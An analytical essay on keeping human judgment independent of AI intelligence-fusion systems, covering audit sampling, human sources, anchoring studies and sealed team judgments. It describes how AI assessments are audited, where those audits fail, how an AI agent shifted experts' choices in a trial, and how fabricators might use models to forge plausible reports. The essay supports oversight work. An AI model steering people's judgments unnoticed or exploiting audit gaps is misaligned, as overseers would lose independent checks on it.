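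The staff can improve the odds on the most important questions by reading a larger share of the reports related to them. Suppose 300 of the day's reports come from the garrison area. Reading 100 of those and 100 of the other 9,700 raises the chance of finding the intercept from 2 percent to 33 percent, but halves the chance of finding an error elsewhere. The staff should define the garrison group by where each report came from, because a model that misjudged the intercept's relevance might leave it out of the group.

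A second model could read all 10,000 reports and flag those it ranks very differently from the first. The staff might spend half their time on the flagged reports, but they should still choose the rest of their reading at random, since the flags will miss errors that both models make. Rebuilding assessments also takes staff time. If each one requires reading 50 original reports, the staff can rebuild four a day only if they do no other auditing.

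### Secrecy, workload and reports read without context

Many readers won't be allowed to open the originals. Directive 206 lets analysts omit details that would make an endnote more highly classified than the text, as long as an authorized person can still find the source. Under ODNI's directive on AI, if a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification and tightest restrictions of all that data. A fusion model with access to every secret program might therefore produce assessments that hardly anyone is allowed to read.

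A searchable archive of all the originals could also let one spy inside the agency identify informants. The agency could keep the archive in separate compartments and clear different auditors for each. Those auditors could check individual links, but none could rebuild an assessment that drew on several compartments. At least a few people would need access to every compartment, and the agency would have to accept that risk. Data retention laws may also require the agency to delete some material. The log should then at least record that the item existed and when the agency deleted it, if the law allows.

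The workload is easier to justify. Reading 200 reports at six minutes each takes 20 hours, about a day's work for three people. That is modest for a large agency, though some reports will need linguists or image specialists, who are often scarce. In a crisis there may be no time to check the originals before a decision. Directive 206 allows agencies to issue urgent products without full sourcing and add it within 30 days, but an attack might be over by then. A commander can still use audits of past assessments to see how often the system has been wrong.

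Raw reports can also mislead people who read them without context. A report of soldiers loading ammunition may describe a live-fire exercise rather than preparation for an attack, and one vivid intercept may impress a commander more than forty dull reports that contradict it. Directive 206 requires analysts to explain a source's relevance when that relevance is clear only in combination with another source. The panel could go further by showing the original alongside related reports and any warnings about the source. For a radar recording, which a commander probably can't interpret, it should also name a specialist to call.

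## Human collection and unaided human judgment as checks

An auditor who rereads every original report still sees only what the agency collected. If no sensor covered the rail yard, the archive contains nothing about it, and someone has to go and collect that information. Even when the archive is complete, there may be no independent judgment of it if every reader already knows that the AI's answer is "exercise".

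Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, calls the two jobs that decision-makers delegate to an intelligence service "senses" and "sense-making". If the service passes much of both jobs to AI, decision-makers depend on a second delegation that they are even less able to check than the first. Human collection restores some independent sensing, and people who judge the evidence before seeing the AI's answer restore some independent sense-making.

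Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. An agency could let AI sort its reports while people keep the authority to decide what to ask and whom to believe.

### Mulligan's case for human sources

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that human intelligence will matter more as AI spreads. He is a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and handles secret sources). His article in the CIA's journal is mostly about what case officers should do and makes few claims about current operations.

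Mulligan first argues that AI makes technical collection cheap, so such collection gives a country less advantage over its rivals. Anyone can already order commercial satellite images that show details about 30 centimeters across. He compares this to horse racing, where statistical models made some gamblers rich until every serious bettor had one. The remaining advantage comes from information only people can get, such as foreign leaders' intentions or files on computers with no network connection.

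In the garrison problem, analysts need to know intentions, because an exercise, a bluff and an attack can look identical from orbit. A human source can be rare and valuable but still wrong, since most people near the garrison don't know the plan. If the commander has told his drivers that they are going on an exercise, ten honest drivers will report an exercise, even if he plans to attack. An agency should therefore record how each source knows what he reports, and give much more weight to someone who has read the orders.

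The second argument concerns disinformation. Mulligan imagines an adversary who generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value, so an intercepted call has a 1 in 11 chance (9 percent) of being genuine. A human agent can complement the intercept because he may know that a minister made a call without knowing what he said. If the agent can tell real calls from fake ones 90 percent of the time, a call he identifies as real has a 47 percent chance of being genuine. If two such agents with independent errors both identify it as real, the chance rises to 89 percent. Human sources could therefore keep an interception program useful, but relying on only one would leave a lot of doubt.

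Mulligan's third argument is that AI may undermine trust in electronic communication, while old methods such as the dead drop, a hidden place where one person leaves a message for another, would keep working. Someone who broke into the agency's network could not alter a note in a dead drop. They could alter the copy once the case officer typed it into that network, so the agency should keep the paper original.

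### Fabricators, double agents and delay

AI also helps people who invent intelligence, though Curveball fooled several agencies without it. An agent can give a language model his colleagues' names, his organization's structure and his past reports, and get back new stories that fit them. Mulligan points out that few people used to have the skill to maintain a false persona and get through vetting. Convincing false documents and photographs used to require an intelligence service's help, so a source who had them was usually a double agent. Now a fabricator can make them alone.

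A fabricator could also mislead the fusion process by asking a popular model for a believable story about the garrison. The model may give him the story that the agency's own model rates most plausible. His report would then seem to confirm the AI assessment, although both came from models trained on similar data.

A double agent is worse, because an adversary controls his reports and can coordinate them with what satellite images show, much as the British coordinated Garbo's reports with their other deceptions. Human sources are also slow. In one scenario that Mulligan quotes, an agent collects a package a week after the case officer hides it, which would be too late if an attack were two days away. Surveillance by AI-controlled cameras and drones will probably make meetings slower still. Human collection can warn of a surprise attack only if the source is already in place and can send an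 urgent message quickly.

### When AI manages the sources

Mulligan wants case officers to use AI in much of their work. This could make them more effective, but some uses would tie human collection to the system it is supposed to check.

| Decision | Possible use of AI | What could go wrong at the garrison |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to meet | An "AI officer" screens people who walk in offering information | A soldier who warns of an attack looks like a fraud to a model that expects an exercise |
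| What to ask | A model suggests topics and wording for a meeting | The case officer asks which units are exercising and never mentions the hospital |
| Whom to believe | Software looks for signs of lying, and drones check that agents live and work as they claim | One mistaken model rejects both an intercept and the source who could confirm it |

Mulligan cites a model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and he expects it to do worse in the field. If it were 80 percent accurate and an agency tested 100 agents, 5 of whom were lying, the model would catch 4 liars but also flag 19 honest agents, so 83 percent of those flagged would be honest. If the agency dropped everyone the model flagged, it would lose a fifth of its honest agents.

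Grunspan and colleagues propose a framework in which collection and analysis continuously adapt to each other, which would make it even harder to keep the two separate. Mulligan's own advice on planning routes suggests a partial solution. He wants case officers to add "independent, idiosyncratic, human judgment" because security services can use the same software to predict where an officer will go. An agency could likewise have case officers write their questions before the model suggests any.

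Training would help as well. Mulligan notes that officers who come across valuable information by chance may not recognize it, and so won't report it. He is writing about technical information on AI, but a case officer who knew how an army prepares for casualties might report the hospital generators without being asked.

AI is less of a threat to human collection as a check when it helps with translation or meeting places than when it chooses sources or judges their honesty. If an agency uses AI to screen visitors or vet agents, that model should not have access to the current assessment, and people should review a random sample of the visitors and agents it rejects.

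### Advice before and after a first judgment

People's conclusions can depend on whether they see someone else's answer before or after the evidence. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), which recruited 312 people, an anchor (a number that can pull an estimate toward itself) had a stronger effect when it came before the evidence. On average, estimates were 51 percent of the way from the anchor to the truth when people saw the anchor first, and 68 percent when they saw it afterward. With an anchor of 20 tanks and a true count of 40, those figures would correspond to estimates of about 30 and 34. The paper's stated effect size, 0.52 standard deviations, is smaller than the roughly 0.8 that its averages imply, so the exact difference is uncertain.

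Deciding before seeing the AI's estimate reduces its pull but does not remove it. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates and then moved about halfway toward the AI's, whether that made their estimates better or worse. Time pressure seemed to strengthen the pull. An analyst who put the chance of an attack at 40 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 10 percent would, at that rate, settle on about 25 percent.

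*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomized trial at Anthropic in which 50 specialists in causal inference used an AI coding agent to evaluate a fictional program for farms. The specialists had to make four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. The agent made the best honest case for an answer picked by coin flip, and the specialists chose that answer 86 percent of the time.

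People who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favored the other side than if it agreed with them. The effect on the final recommendation, to expand or end the program, was 17 points and could be due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, mentions that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration doesn't matter much, because an 86 percent rate is so far from the 50 percent expected by chance.

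Both answers were reasonable, so the specialists were not wrong to follow the agent. But they provided little independent judgment on those choices, and most did not seem to notice. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a similar result in which manipulated listing prices influenced real estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the real estate agents largely denied it. An agency therefore can't find out how independent its analysts are by asking them.

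*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for keeping first judgments separate. It compares the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects an AI recommendation, with one in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person decides if they disagree. The independent arrangement was more accurate in every dataset. Berger and colleagues attribute this to people's limited ability to tell good AI advice from bad. Part of the gain could come from adding a second person, which also raises the cost.

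AI advice can also stop people from leaving a question open. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment on 30 percentage points fewer answers when advice was available, and their accuracy was 17 points lower. Raising the stakes reduced the accuracy loss to about 11 points but did not significantly change people's reluctance to withhold judgment. At the garrison, "I can't tell an exercise from a bluff" may be the most accurate answer, so an analyst should be able to record it before seeing a more definite answer from an AI.

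### Shared assistants and lost practice

If one assistant influences many analysts in the same direction, their judgments will converge. The Anthropic trial's results suggest how large this effect could be, although the trial did not test it directly because a coin flip set each agent's preferences. If two analysts have assistants with the same preference and each follows it 86 percent of the time, independently of the other, they will make the same choice 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if each chose between the two options at random. They will agree on all four choices 33 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent.

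Their written reasons may converge too. In the trial, 77 percent of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. A reviewer who received two such reports could easily think that two people had reached the same conclusion independently. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus.

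In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that shared models reduce the variety of thinking that lets some people recognize what the models miss. They also argue that military commanders develop intuition through practice, and that AI gradually deprives them of it. Their theory of skill loss is plausible, but they support it mainly with Clausewitz's account of command rather than with measurements.

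Experiments on people using AI provide only indirect evidence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less. If checking depends on expertise, and analysts gain expertise by doing the work themselves, heavy delegation could eventually leave an agency with fewer people able to check. Expertise does not always protect against mistakes, however, as The Transmitter reports that among 50 professional mammogram readers, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

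None of this shows that skills decline after months of regular use. An agency could test for that by having analysts solve problems without AI before they receive a new tool and again a year later, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who have not yet received it.

### A small team with sealed judgments

A workable arrangement would combine both checks for a few important questions. Suppose an agency sets up a team of six that includes a linguist, an imagery specialist and a logistics analyst. The team has a few human sources of its own, a guaranteed share of satellite time and the authority to decide what to ask for. For each question, it follows four steps:

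1. Each member studies the team's own evidence and records probabilities for exercise, bluff and attack, with reasons. The software adds the time and locks the record.
2. Members read the evidence that the fusion system used, without its conclusion, and lock a second judgment.
3. They open the AI assessment and compare it with both judgments.
4. They investigate the differences and may revise their views, but the locked records stay on file.

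Locking matters because people who decide first may still drop their view once they see the AI's. Two sealed judgments also help to locate a disagreement:

| Chance of attack on the team's own evidence | After adding the system's evidence | AI assessment | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 15% | The evidence: what does the system have that the team lacked, and is it reliable? |
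| 40% | 40% | 15% | The reasoning, or evidence from the team that the AI never received |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | Sources or assumptions that both share |

The seal protects a judgment only from today's AI assessment. A team that has read the system's reports every morning for three years will have absorbed many of its assumptions. Some members should come from outside the subject, and the team should work without the usual assistant. Working without it may soon take special effort, since the CIA expects to have AI coworkers in all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Urgent warnings should go to the commander immediately, even if the team has not finished.

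Six people working 40 hours a week can cover four questions a week if each takes 60 hours, a tiny fraction of what an automated system handles. Using human sources also costs money and puts them in danger. Mulligan writes that the gentlest outcome for a captured agent is imprisonment, so an agency should not recruit a second network just to make its procedures look thorough. For some questions, the team might do better with diplomats, commercial imagery or officers who can visit the area openly.

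### Using a less accurate channel

One objection is that people do many of these tasks worse than current models, and the Anthropic trial supports it. IT之家 reports that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it, and that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The team could reduce such mistakes by locking its judgments and then using AI to check its calculations.

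People who are less accurate than an AI can still improve the final answer if the gap is small enough. Suppose an AI is right on 85 percent of yes-or-no questions, people are right on 75 percent, and all their errors are independent. If a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI, the final answer is right 88 percent of the time. If people are right only 65 percent of the time, the final answer is right 81 percent of the time, and the agency would do better to accept the AI's answer. People need to be right a little over 70 percent of the time to break even, and more often if they and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

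A human team that is not accurate enough to overrule the AI can still expose its errors. Suppose several AI channels all give the same answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are wrong on 50. A human team is wrong on 25 of those 50 and on 240 of the others. The team disagrees with the AI channels 265 times and is right in 25 of those cases, about one in eleven. Comparing the AI channels with each other would not have revealed those 25 errors.

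Investigating eleven disagreements to find one error isn't worthwhile for routine questions, but it could be when the error would leave a border undefended. A disagreement also takes much less work to resolve when it comes with new evidence. If the team predicts an attack because its source at the rail yard saw ammunition, the agency knows where to point the next satellite.
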